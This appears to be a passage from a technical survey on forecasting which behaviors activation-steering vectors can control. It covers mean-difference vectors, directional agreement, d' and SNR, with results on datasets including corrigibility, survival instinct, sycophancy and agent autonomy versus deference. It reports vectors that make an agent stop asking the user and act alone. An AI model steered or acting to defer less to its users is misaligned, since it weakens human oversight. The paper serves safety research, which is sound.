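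Different definitions of success could alone produce much of this conflict. For example, at four increasing strengths, a vector for emojis might produce good answers with emojis in 10%, 30%, 30% and 0% of replies, and rows of emojis with no answer in 0%, 10%, 60% and 100%. A judge who looks only for emojis and reports the best strength would give the vector a score of 100%. Under ASTEER's rules, its success rate over the four strengths would be 17.5%. Formatting is especially prone to this problem because an incoherent reply can still be full of emojis or em dashes, but is less likely to sound recognizably like a lawyer. In Bas and Novak's data, format-like traits were among the few that kept increasing with stronger steering, even as coherence fell toward zero.

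The studies also use different targets. Capitalization, em dashes and double spacing are habits that run through a whole text, while many of ASTEER's low-level concepts require a fixed phrase or an exact count. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two factors by taking targets from three domains and making each one progressively stricter. In the sentiment domain, the broadest target is enthusiasm, the next is celebratory emphasis, and the strictest is the word "hooray". For language features, the targets narrow from redundancy in general to immediate paraphrase to the characters "(i.e.,". The table shows how well Gemma-2-9B expressed each target when steered with mean-difference vectors, on a scale from 0 to 4, with the unsteered model's score in parentheses.

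| Domain | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language features | 3.12 (1.16) | 2.70 (0.95) | 0.14 (0.14) |
| Personality | 3.16 (0.45) | 3.17 (0.79) | 0.05 (0.05) |
| Sentiment | 2.79 (1.40) | 2.83 (1.18) | 0.07 (0.00) |

Scores here depend much more on how exact the target is than on its domain. Broad language features and broad personality traits score about the same, and scores in both domains fall almost to zero when the target is a particular string. On the other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, no exact-wording score was above 0.41. Xu and colleagues had only five validation questions per concept for choosing the steering strength, but bad tuning is an unlikely explanation because stronger steering often damaged the rest of the reply without producing the required words.

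Steering can achieve exact wording, so the limit seems to lie in these particular vectors. In the same experiments, vectors trained directly on preferred and rejected answers scored between 0.72 and 2.34 on the strictest targets. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) succeeded even with mean differences, comparing prompts that ask for a certain word with the same prompts without the request. Twenty examples were enough for a vector that made the word appear noticeably more often. Xu and colleagues' pairs are finished answers that differ as little as possible, so the word itself may affect only a few of the activations in each answer. A request for the word could have a stronger effect on the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to write.

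Stolfo and colleagues checked their results with a program, so a lenient judge could not have inflated them. Across four models, format vectors raised the share of replies that met a requirement from about 10% to about 30% when the prompt didn't state the requirement. Steering worked well for lowercase and highlighted text but not for ending with a given sentence, probably because the sentence was different for each prompt and averaging many such requests doesn't preserve any one sentence.

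Their attempt to ban words shows that a steering vector's description can be misleading. A vector built from requests to avoid a word made that word more likely, because mentioning the word in the request primes the model to use it, and the vector captures this effect. Subtracting the vector for including the word did suppress it. Uppercase may involve a similar mismatch. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compared two steering methods on Gemma-2-9B. One used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When the prompt asked for uppercase, the most active features included two about legal terms and the conditions in user agreements, where capitals are common. Steering with the most active features did not produce uppercase text.

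"Formatting" is too broad a category to be much use in predicting whether steering will work. A more informative distinction is whether the target is a general tendency that can appear anywhere in a reply or a specific string, count or position. Steering with mean differences between finished answers will probably fail on specific strings, counts and positions, whatever the topic.

### Five trait names and one shared disposition

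Any forecast from a description also assumes that the model has something corresponding to the behavior it names. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested steering on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B for five traits that matter for AI agents. To make each steering vector, Yap trained a probe on sparse-autoencoder features and converted it into a direction in the model's activations. The steered model worked through 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help.

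Yap measured the traits by counting these actions. Autonomy means never asking the user, and deference means asking at least once. Tool use is the number of other tool calls, persistence is the number of turns, and risk is the share of calls that run code or write files. The table gives the effect of each vector at a strength of 2 as Cohen's d, the change in the mean divided by the standard deviation.

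| Vector built for | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool-use eagerness | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

None of the five steering vectors had its largest effect on the trait it was built for. All five made the model ask the user less often, including the deference vector, which should have made it ask more. The persistence vector reduced persistence. Yap concludes that the vectors mostly change one disposition, whether the model acts independently or defers to the user, and that the individual traits show up only in details such as which tool the model chooses. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, up from none. With the tool-use vector at a strength of 3, 88% of tool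 calls were web searches.

The measures exaggerate how much the five vectors share a tendency to act. Deference is the reverse of autonomy, as Yap acknowledges, and the risk share rises automatically when the model asks the user fewer questions, because those questions count toward the total. A model that calls no tools also counts as fully autonomous. This matters most for the persistence and risk vectors, which have the highest autonomy scores but, according to Yap, mainly stopped the model from asking without making it do anything else. The evidence for a shared tendency is therefore weak for these two vectors, though it is good for the other three.

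Even so, no one would have predicted the result from the vectors' names or geometry. The five vectors were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine similarity above 0.09, which would normally suggest five separate traits. Most came from different layers, where cosine similarity means less, but the two from the same layer were also nearly perpendicular. Different directions can evidently push the model toward the same change in behavior.

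Other traits overlap much less. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness also increased the model's carelessness, but only 18% as much as it increased nervousness. Correlations between traits in people help somewhat in predicting which traits will shift together in a model, at least under fine-tuning. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) matched model traits to human ones and used these correlations to predict how far training on one trait would shift another. Across 1,909 trait pairs from three models, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.32. A developer who steers for one trait will therefore usually have to measure related traits to find out what else has changed.

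## Consistency of the difference vectors

A description of a behavior is a weak guide to whether a model can be steered on it, so most attempts at forecasting start from the model's activations. The measurement that takes the least compute is how closely the difference vectors that CAA averages agree in direction. Their mean represents them well if they mostly point the same way, but it may fit few of them if they point in many directions. Building the steering vector already produces these difference vectors, so measuring their agreement requires no further runs of the model and no generated text.

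### Two formulas for directional agreement

Researchers compute directional agreement in two ways. Call the difference vectors $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_N$ and their mean, the steering vector, $s$. The first version averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of difference vectors, and the second averages the cosine similarity between each difference vector and the mean:

$$A_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j), \qquad A_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(\Delta_i, s).$$

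The second number is usually much larger. To see why, suppose every difference vector has length 1, and write $u_i$ for the vectors and $\bar u$ for their mean. The cosine between $u_i$ and the mean is $u_i \cdot \bar u / \lVert \bar u \rVert$. Averaging over $i$ turns $u_i$ into $\bar u$, which gives $\bar u \cdot \bar u / \lVert \bar u \rVert = \lVert \bar u \rVert$. Agreement with the mean is therefore just the length of the mean. The squared length is the average of all $N^2$ dot products, of which $N$ are a vector with itself and equal 1:

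$$A_{\text{mean}}^2 = \lVert \bar u \rVert^2 = A_{\text{pair}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{pair}}}{N}.$$

With many examples, the last term vanishes, and agreement with the mean is the square root of pairwise agreement. A pairwise agreement of 0.25 corresponds to an agreement with the mean of 0.5, and 0.04 corresponds to 0.2. Two papers could therefore report 0.25 and 0.5 for the same data if they used different measures.

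The last term matters when there are few example pairs. Each vector is compared with a mean that includes it, which makes the agreement look higher than it should. Ten unrelated vectors have an agreement of 0.32 with their own mean, while 250 have 0.06.

The relation is only approximate because real difference vectors vary in length, and longer ones affect the mean more. It should still hold fairly well for the datasets discussed here, since Braun found that the lengths within each dataset cluster around their average.

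### Scattered and opposed differences

Low agreement can arise in two ways. In the first, the difference vectors share a direction, but each also has a large component of its own. Suppose there are 100 difference vectors of length 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, each with a component of 0.5 along the shared direction and the rest along a private direction orthogonal to all the others. Any two of the vectors have a cosine of 0.25, and their average cosine with the mean is 0.51. Averaging shrinks the private parts but keeps the shared part, so the steering vector points almost exactly along the shared direction.

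If 100 unit vectors lie on one line, with 60 pointing one way and 40 the other, their mean points with the majority but has a length of only 0.2. The cosine with the mean is 1 for 60 vectors and −1 for 40, so it averages 0.2, and the average cosine between pairs is 0.03. With an even split, the mean would be zero and there would be no steering vector.

Scatter could also produce an agreement of about 0.2, if the shared component were 0.2 instead of 0.5. The steering vector would then have a small positive component along every example's own difference vector, so it might steer every input the right way. With two opposed groups, it points exactly the wrong way for 40% of the examples. A histogram of the cosines distinguishes the two cases, so it is worth plotting before relying on the average.

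### Agreement and steering success in 36 datasets

Braun and colleagues tested agreement as a predictor on the 36 datasets and the Llama-2-7B-Chat model described earlier. They computed each dataset's agreement from the 250 contrastive pairs used to compute its steering vector, and measured steering on 500 other questions. They then ranked the datasets by slope and divided them into groups of six. The last column below shows their figures converted to pairwise agreement with the formula above.

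| Steerability rank | Agreement with the mean | Approximate pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 7–12 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 13–18 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 19–24 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 25–30 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 31–36 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Agreement falls steadily from the most steerable group to the least. Even in the top group it is modest, with a cosine of 0.48, or an angle of about 61 degrees. The steering direction therefore accounts for only about a quarter of a typical difference vector's squared length. Evidently, steering can work well as long as the examples share some similarity, even if they don't look alike overall.

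Datasets with higher agreement tended to have a larger mean effect and fewer anti-steerable inputs, and both rank correlations were statistically significant. The share of anti-steerable inputs averaged 17.5% in the top six datasets, compared with 33.2% overall. Bhattarai and Alhanai found Pearson correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 between agreement and steerability in six newer models, so the pattern is not limited to Llama 2.

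However, part of the link with effect size comes from the method itself. CAA does not rescale its steering vector, which is shorter when the difference vectors it averages disagree. Braun found that the typical difference vector was about 2 times as long as the steering vector for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 times as long for the least steerable. (If the difference vectors all have the same length, this ratio is exactly 1 divided by their agreement with the mean, which gives 2.1 for an agreement of 0.48 and 5.3 for 0.19.) At a steering strength of 1, the vector added for the least steerable datasets is therefore less than half as long, relative to their difference vectors, as the one added for the most steerable. Some of the least steerable datasets may show small effects only because the added vector is short.

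Rescaling all the steering vectors to a common length before comparing effects would show how much of the correlation remains. Until then, the link with anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because a longer vector moves an input further but doesn't change the direction it moves if the response is roughly linear.

Braun claims only a correlation between agreement and steering success. Both may result from the model representing the behavior along one coherent direction, and nobody can yet manipulate that representation to test this. This uncertainty matters little for forecasting, as long as the correlation holds for new behaviors.

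### How quickly the steering vector settles

If difference vectors point in similar directions, a few of them should be enough to find their common direction. Braun tested this by drawing small random samples from 500 pairs, 25 samples of each size, and comparing the steering vector from each sample with the vector from all 500. For more steerable behaviors, it took fewer pairs to get a vector close to the one from all 500.

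This is the same property measured in another way. Under scatter, the mean of $n$ unit vectors has a component $A$ along the shared direction, where $A$ is the large-sample agreement with the mean, and its total length is $\sqrt{A^2 + (1 - A^2)/n}$. Its cosine with the final vector should therefore be about

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{A^2 + (1 - A^2)/n}}.$$

For ten pairs, the formula predicts a cosine with the final vector of 0.87 when agreement is 0.48 and 0.52 when it is 0.19. Braun's results for small samples are very close to these predictions, averaging 0.89 for the six most steerable datasets and 0.50 for the six least steerable. So fast convergence shouldn't count as independent evidence that a behavior can be steered. It is useful mainly for planning how many pairs to collect. To reach a cosine of 0.9, the formula calls for about 110 pairs when agreement is 0.19 and about 15 when it is 0.48.

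In the convergence results, the small-sample similarities of the 36 datasets have a Spearman correlation of about 0.74 with steerability. The correlation is strong, but the datasets ranked 29th and 32nd in steerability are exceptions. Their similarities are 0.87 and 0.90, as high as those of the most steerable datasets, yet steering does little for them. A direction can be consistent without representing the intended concept, and Tan and colleagues warn that a vector may capture features of the prompt template instead.

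The dataset ranked 34th fails differently. Its similarity to the final vector averages 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.65 across draws. With a spread that large, some samples must have produced a vector pointing away from the final one. Two other datasets in the bottom six show the same pattern. Opposed groups of difference vectors would produce it, because a small sample can easily draw most of its vectors from the group pointing away from the final vector. Scatter over thousands of dimensions would not, because every sample would miss the final direction by about the same angle.

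In every dataset, the lengths of the difference vectors have a single peak. Braun concludes that distributions with several peaks are not the reason some behaviors steer badly, but the lengths can't rule out two groups of vectors pointing in opposite directions, since both groups can have the same lengths. In at least three of the worst datasets, the vectors seem more likely to form two such groups than to be scattered. The answer tokens are the obvious possible cause, since the difference vector runs from "No" to "Yes" on some questions and from "Yes" to "No" on others.

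### Seven ways to write the training prompts

The contrastive pairs so far differ only in the answer appended to the question. Braun and colleagues call these prompts prefilled, and they tried two other ways to create a contrast. The first puts an instruction before the question. For the dataset on accepting a neutral change of goal, the positive instruction is to answer as someone willing to accept such changes, and the negative one is to answer as someone who resists them. The second puts five solved examples before the question, with answers that show either the behavior or its opposite.

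The three components can be combined in seven ways, excluding the case with none of them, where the two prompts would be identical. The activation comes from the answer token when the answer is prefilled and from the last token of the prompt otherwise.

The effect in the table is the mean change in propensity over all 36 datasets at a strength of 1. The last column is the average similarity between vectors from small samples and the vector from all pairs. This similarity rises with agreement.

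| Training prompt | Mean effect | Anti-steerable inputs | Small-sample similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 1.30 | 33.2% | 0.75 |
| Instruction | 0.91 | 29.2% | 0.98 |
| Five examples | 0.79 | 34.7% | 0.96 |
| Prefilled answer and instruction | 1.05 | 37.4% | 0.87 |
| Prefilled answer and five examples | 0.63 | 42.9% | 0.83 |
| Instruction and five examples | 0.99 | 29.9% | 0.96 |
| All three | 0.58 | 42.8% | 0.88 |

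Every prompt type worked on average, and none was clearly best. The plain prefilled prompts had the largest mean effect, although Braun notes that the test format most resembles these prompts and may favor them. The same datasets steered well with each prompt type, and the correlation across datasets was above 0.8 for many pairs of types.

Yet vectors built for the same behavior from different types of prompt were often very different, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The highest similarities, from 0.61 up, were among the three types that add something to a prefilled answer. Vectors from the three types without a prefilled answer had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another. Braun and colleagues point out that choosing an answer and continuing after one require different computations, which would explain some of the distance between prefilled and other prompts.

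Braun interprets nearly perpendicular vectors that steer equally well as different linear approximations of one nonlinear representation. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the vectors share a direction and only that direction affects the answer. Two vectors of length 1 that each have a component of 0.26 along a shared direction, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of 0.07. They would steer equally well because their components along that direction are equal, and the remaining 93% of each vector's squared length would have no effect on the answer.

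These results fit less well with the idea that the vectors are interchangeable. On individual questions, success with one type of prompt poorly predicted success with another, and for vectors built from five examples, the correlation with many other types was negative. So which inputs are anti-steerable depends partly on how the experimenter built the vector. Agreement among the difference vectors may help predict how many inputs will be anti-steerable, but it can't identify which ones.

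### When agreement comes from the wording

The last column of the table is evidence against using agreement as a universal score. Instructions raised the small-sample similarity from 0.75 to 0.98. If the samples had ten pairs, the convergence formula converts these figures to agreements of about 0.33 and 0.85. The first matches the average of the six groups in the earlier table, which suggests the conversion is sound. Among prefilled prompts, a difference half as large separates the best datasets from the worst. But the increase from instructions came with a smaller mean effect, and the share of anti-steerable inputs fell by only four percentage points.

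The likely reason is that all positive prompts in a dataset share one instruction and all negative prompts share another. The difference between the two instructions adds roughly the same vector to every difference vector. Suppose the parts that depend on the question have length 1 and are all perpendicular, so that alone they agree no more than chance. If each difference vector also includes a common vector of length 2, perpendicular to the rest, then any two difference vectors have a cosine of 4/5, and their agreement with the mean is about 0.89.

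That common vector may well include the behavior, since the instruction describes it, but it will also include whatever else distinguishes the two texts. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which automatically constructs contrasts to steer a model from one word to another, lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing among the features that often differ between positive and negative prompts. All of these differences raise agreement, because agreement measures only whether the differences are consistent, regardless of what they consist of.

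Prefilled prompts can also make the measured consistency too low. Suppose the behavior contributes the same vector of length 1 to every pair, and the answer letter contributes a perpendicular vector of length 2 whose sign depends on whether A or B is the positive answer. If A and B are the positive answer equally often, the letter vectors cancel in the average, and the steering vector is exactly the behavior's vector. But its cosine similarity with each difference vector is only $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. This behavior would score slightly below the top group in Braun's data, even though the model represents it with complete consistency.

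Agreement values are therefore comparable only between behaviors whose vectors come from the same model, layer, token position and kind of prompt, and from a similar number of pairs. For example, a cutoff of 0.4 would separate good datasets from mediocre ones among the prefilled prompts, but all 36 datasets would probably pass it when the pairs come from instructions.

Using one recipe throughout is necessary but may not be enough. With instructions alone, the small-sample similarities of all 36 datasets lie between 0.96 and 1.00. All six of the least steerable datasets score 0.99, but only three of the six most steerable do. The datasets still differed greatly in how well they steered, with anti-steerable inputs making up 9.5% in the top six and 29.2% overall. When answers were prefilled, agreement seems to have predicted steering because agreement could vary with the content of the questions.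 It varies little when a fixed instruction dominates every pair.

Two changes might make the measurement more informative, though no published work has tested either. With instructions, an experimenter could write several differently worded pairs for each behavior and compare difference vectors only across wordings. A phrase repeated in every prompt would then no longer count as agreement. With prefilled answers, the experimenter could average a difference vector in which A is the positive answer with one in which B is, which would remove the effect of the letter before the comparison. In the example above, that would raise agreement from 0.45 to 1.

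Unlike the steering vector, the agreement between difference vectors also depends on how the experimenter pairs positive and negative examples. If each positive answer were paired with the negative answer to a different question, every difference vector would also include the difference in topic. This would lower the agreement without changing the effect of steering.

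## Separation between positive and negative activations

Researchers measure separation by treating the positive and negative activations as two clouds of points and comparing the distance between the clouds with their width. The result doesn't depend on how the experimenter pairs positive and negative examples. If the clouds barely overlap, the model seems to represent the behavior and its absence as distinct states, so moving an activation from one cloud to the other should change what the model does. The same move may change little if the clouds overlap heavily.

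### Projecting activations onto a line

Braun and colleagues measure separation with the discriminability index, d'. They draw a line through the mean of the positive activations and the mean of the negative ones. This line runs along the steering vector $s$. If $m$ is the midpoint between the means, the position of an activation $a$ along the line is

$$\kappa = 2\,\frac{(a - m)\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}.$$

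The factor of 2 puts the positive mean at +1 and the negative mean at −1, so the gap between them is always 2. Dividing this gap by the pooled standard deviation of the positions gives

$$d' = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{var}\kappa^+ + \operatorname{var}\kappa^-\right)}}.$$

Suppose activations had two coordinates, with positive activations (4, 1), (2, 3) and (3, −1) and negative ones (1, 1), (−1, 3) and (0, −1). The means are (3, 1) and (0, 1), so the steering vector is (3, 0) and the midpoint is (1.5, 1). The positive activations project to 1.67, 0.33 and 1, and the negative ones to −0.33, −1.67 and −1. The standard deviation within each class is 0.67, so d' is 2/0.67 = 3. The second coordinate varies more than the first but doesn't affect d', because the steering vector points along the first.

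If the positions in the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff at the midpoint misclassifies 31% of activations when d' is 1, 16% when it is 2 and 7% when it is 3. Braun found that d' correlated significantly with three other measures of how much two distributions overlap. He prefers d' because it keeps rising as the distributions move apart, even after they stop overlapping.

Adding the steering vector at a strength of 1 moves every activation 2 units along the line, which equals d' standard deviations. This takes 93% of the negative activations past the midpoint when d' is 3, but only 69% when d' is 1. Overlap can therefore explain why some answers don't flip. It can't by itself explain anti-steerable inputs, because steering moves every activation the same distance toward the positive side. On those inputs, this move must somehow make the behavior less likely through its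 effect on later layers.

### Counting the noise in every direction

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the same gap with the spread in all directions, instead of only the spread along the line:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}.$$

Here $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and the trace, Tr, adds up the variances of all the coordinates. In the example above, the squared length of the steering vector is 9. Each class has a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second, so the SNR is 9/(5 + 5) = 0.9.

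The two measures are equivalent when the noise is the same in every direction. Suppose both classes have variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The total variance is then $2d\sigma^2$, which makes the SNR $\lVert s\rVert^2 / (2d\sigma^2)$. Along the line, the means are $\lVert s\rVert$ apart and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, so $d' = \lVert s\rVert/\sigma$. It follows that

$$d'^2 = 2d \cdot \text{SNR}.$$

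In 4,096 dimensions, an SNR of 0.001 corresponds to a d' of 2.9, which is good separation. The SNR is so low because it includes noise from thousands of directions perpendicular to the line, which doesn't make the two classes overlap along it. Real noise differs between directions, so the relation doesn't hold exactly. In the two-coordinate example, the formula gives a $d'^2$ of 3.6 instead of the true 9, because the activations vary less along the line than across it.

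SNR is also closely related to directional agreement. If the two members of each pair varied independently, a typical difference vector would have a squared length of $\lVert s\rVert^2$ plus the total variance. Its agreement with the mean would be about $\sqrt{\text{SNR}/(1+\text{SNR})}$, so the two measures would rank behaviors in the same order. In practice, both members of a pair contain the same question, and whatever it adds to both activations cancels in the difference vector but still counts as noise in the SNR.

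### Manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension

Two further measures describe the shape of the clouds of positive and negative activations. The first, manifold capacity, comes from research on object recognition. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) used it to show that image networks make different objects easier to separate from one layer to the next. The version that researchers have tried on steering uses an estimator from *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026). The estimator projects both clouds onto random subspaces and checks whether a flat boundary can still separate them. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time, and the capacity of two clouds is 2 divided by that number. Capacity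 therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as the critical dimension rises from 20 to 200.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe a set of points. Points on a curved sheet have an intrinsic dimension of 2, even in a 4,096-dimensional space. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) estimates it from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbors. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first with probability $2^{-d}$, which is 1/2 on a line and about 1/1,000 in ten dimensions. For steering, researchers apply the estimator to the difference vectors, so it measures how many ways those vectors vary, not how far apart the two classes are.

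### Separation in Braun's 36 datasets

Across his 36 datasets, Braun found that behaviors with a higher d' tended to have a higher steerability rank, a larger mean effect and fewer anti-steerable inputs. All three correlations were statistically significant. In the most steerable datasets, the positive and negative activations formed two narrow clusters with no overlap along the line. In the nine least steerable, the clusters were wider and overlapped. (In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak found no such relation across 50 behaviors, but they compared activation differences without dividing by the spread.)

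The line between the means isn't necessarily the one that separates the classes best, so Braun also tested two other directions, each fitted to 500 positive and 500 negative activations. One came from logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The other came from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which maximizes the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. The LDA solution is $w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1} s$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the pooled within-class covariance. Multiplying by $\Sigma_W^{-1}$ turns the line toward directions in which each class varies little.

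The d' values on the logistic regression line correlated significantly with those on the mean-difference line and with those on the LDA line, but the latter two did not correlate significantly with each other. Separation along the LDA line hardly changed over the most steerable three quarters of the datasets. Braun suggests that the clusters have a complex geometry, but still concludes that separation predicts reliable steering whichever line is used. His LDA results don't support that conclusion. They probably don't count against the mean-difference line either, because LDA is unsuited to data with so many dimensions and so few points.

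### Why training data exaggerate separation

A straight line can split any three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, as long as the points don't lie in a row. In $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can split any $d + 1$ points in general position (without coincidental alignments), however they are labeled. Braun's 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions are far below this limit, so a classifier could separate them perfectly even if the labels were random. Randomly labeled points without structure remain separable with high probability even beyond the limit, until there are about two per dimension, or 8,192 here, according to Cohen and colleagues.

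LDA has a worse version of this problem. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, explain that when the number of dimensions is at least the number of points minus one, there are directions along which all points in a class project to the same value. The within-class spread along these directions is zero, so LDA's ratio is not well defined and d' would be infinite. Braun's finite values presumably depend on how his software handled this.

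Logistic regression may have avoided the problem through regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted weights small. Carmichael and Marron prove that another linear classifier, the support vector machine, gives exactly the mean-difference direction when the classes are equally large and the regularization is strong enough. If logistic regression behaves similarly, its agreement with the mean-difference line is less independent than it looks.

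The mean-difference line exaggerates separation too, although nobody fits it to split the classes. Suppose there is no behavior to find, and 250 "positive" and 250 "negative" activations come from the same distribution, with independent noise of variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. The true d' is zero. But each class mean is slightly off in every dimension, with a variance of 1/250, so the difference between the means has a variance of 2/250 per dimension. Over all dimensions, its expected squared length is

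$$4{,}096 \times \frac{2}{250} \approx 32.8.$$

The two means are therefore about 5.7 apart, while the standard deviation along the line is still 1, so d' on the training data is about 5.7. That would normally indicate almost perfect separation, but new activations from the same source would not separate at all.

If the true means are a distance $D$ apart and each class has $n$ examples, the training d' is about $\sqrt{D^2 + 2d/n}$. New activations projected onto the same line have a d' of about $D^2/\sqrt{D^2 + 2d/n}$.

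| True distance between the means | d' on training data | d' on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 8.7 |

The training values are almost the same in the first two rows, so they are least informative about the behaviors where a forecast is most needed. SNR has the same problem, because pure noise gives a value of about $1/n$ instead of zero (0.004 in this example).

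Real activations have fewer effective dimensions than this, because their noise is concentrated in certain directions. The noise calculation should therefore set $d$ to the participation ratio, which is the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the cloud's principal axes. If this ratio were 100, pure noise would give a training d' of only 0.9.

Measurements on newer models confirm that the number of effective dimensions is well below 4,096. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 300 training examples per behavior, mainly to choose which layer to steer. With that many examples, independent noise in every dimension would have given a d' of about 5. The highest training d' at any layer was about 1.7 to 2.5 for survival instinct and sycophancy. Even if the lowest of these values came entirely from noise, the formula would give at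 most about 430 effective dimensions.

For short-sighted rewards, corrigibility and hallucination, the highest values were roughly 5 to 10, and much of that separation was real. Hundia and colleagues had the steered models answer new questions, ran each answer through the unsteered model, and checked which side of the midpoint its activation fell on. The correlation between the side and the chosen answer was 0.92 to 1.00 for these three behaviors, but −0.07 to 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy. The match was inconsistent when the models wrote free text.

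Braun computed d' on the same activations that defined the line, so his values are too high to some degree. His ranking of the datasets may still be about right if the error is similar for all of them, but a dataset with more varied questions probably has more effective dimensions and a larger error. The experimenter can avoid this error without extra runs of the model by drawing the line using half of the activations and computing d' on the other half.

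### SNR in six models

Bhattarai and Alhanai ran the broadest test of separation so far, using 26 datasets on personas, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. The truthfulness datasets cover different kinds of truth, such as facts about the world and facts within a fictional story. Each pair in the safety datasets contrasts a safe answer with an unsafe one. They computed the CAA vector and the separation measures on one half of each dataset and the steerability slope on the other half. A quirk of the training half could therefore raise the SNR, but it could not also raise the slope.

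They treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation. The table shows the Pearson correlations between each measure and steerability.

| Measure | Range across the six models | All models, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Agreement with the mean | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 |

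The last column is the most relevant for comparing behaviors because it controls for differences between layers. Some layers may have both low separation and low steerability for every dataset, which would produce a correlation even if separation didn't predict which behaviors are more steerable. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore subtracted each layer's average from both quantities before correlating them. SNR lost little of its predictive power, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 in the individual models, but intrinsic dimension lost nearly all of its predictive power.

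SNR's lead over agreement disappears when the correlations use ranks. After controlling for layer, the two measures' rank correlations with steerability differ by at most 0.01 in every model and range from 0.67 to 0.80. Someone who only needs to choose which behaviors to try first can use either measure.

The figure of 0.74 is less certain than it would be if all the observations were independent. Each dataset contributes one observation per layer, and neighboring layers of the same model usually give similar results. If only the 38 datasets are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.86.

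Without any controls, the correlation over all models, datasets and layers is 0.76, so SNR accounts for 58% of the variance in steerability. If both quantities follow a bivariate normal distribution, a behavior above the median on SNR has a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.76)}{\pi} \approx 0.77$$

of also being above the median on steerability. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. A behavior one standard deviation above average on SNR still has a 12% chance of being less steerable than average. That is good enough for deciding what to test first, but not for skipping the test.

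SNR correlated with steerability within each type of dataset, so the correlation does not come merely from one type being easier to steer than another. Among the persona datasets, the correlation was 0.58 to 0.81, depending on the model, and it was generally at least as high for truthfulness and safety. Intrinsic dimension correlated positively with steerability for safety and truthfulness but negatively for personas, so a high value does not consistently indicate that a dataset is easier or harder to steer.

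Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested the two parts of SNR separately on the persona datasets, which helps show how much of the correlation comes from the length of the steering vector. In the four Qwen and Gemma models, its squared length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72. In the two Llama models, that correlation was only −0.03 and 0.12, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for SNR. Dividing by the spread therefore improves the prediction in most models, and nearly all of the correlation in Llama depends on it. In the smaller Qwen model, however, length alone predicted steerability better than SNR.

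### Does high SNR mean that the vector found the right direction?

To find out why separation predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behavior. The setup imitates superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions have to overlap. Each artificial activation is a sum

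$$x = \alpha v_0 + \sum_i \beta_i v_i,$$

where $v_0$ is the direction of the target feature and the other $v_i$ are background features. The strength of the target, $\alpha$, is higher on average in positive examples than in negative ones. The background strengths have the same distribution in both classes, and only 20 to 120 of them are active at a time. Bhattarai and Alhanai computed a CAA vector from 400 pairs and repeated this 6,000 times, varying the number of dimensions and features, their overlap and the gap between the classes.

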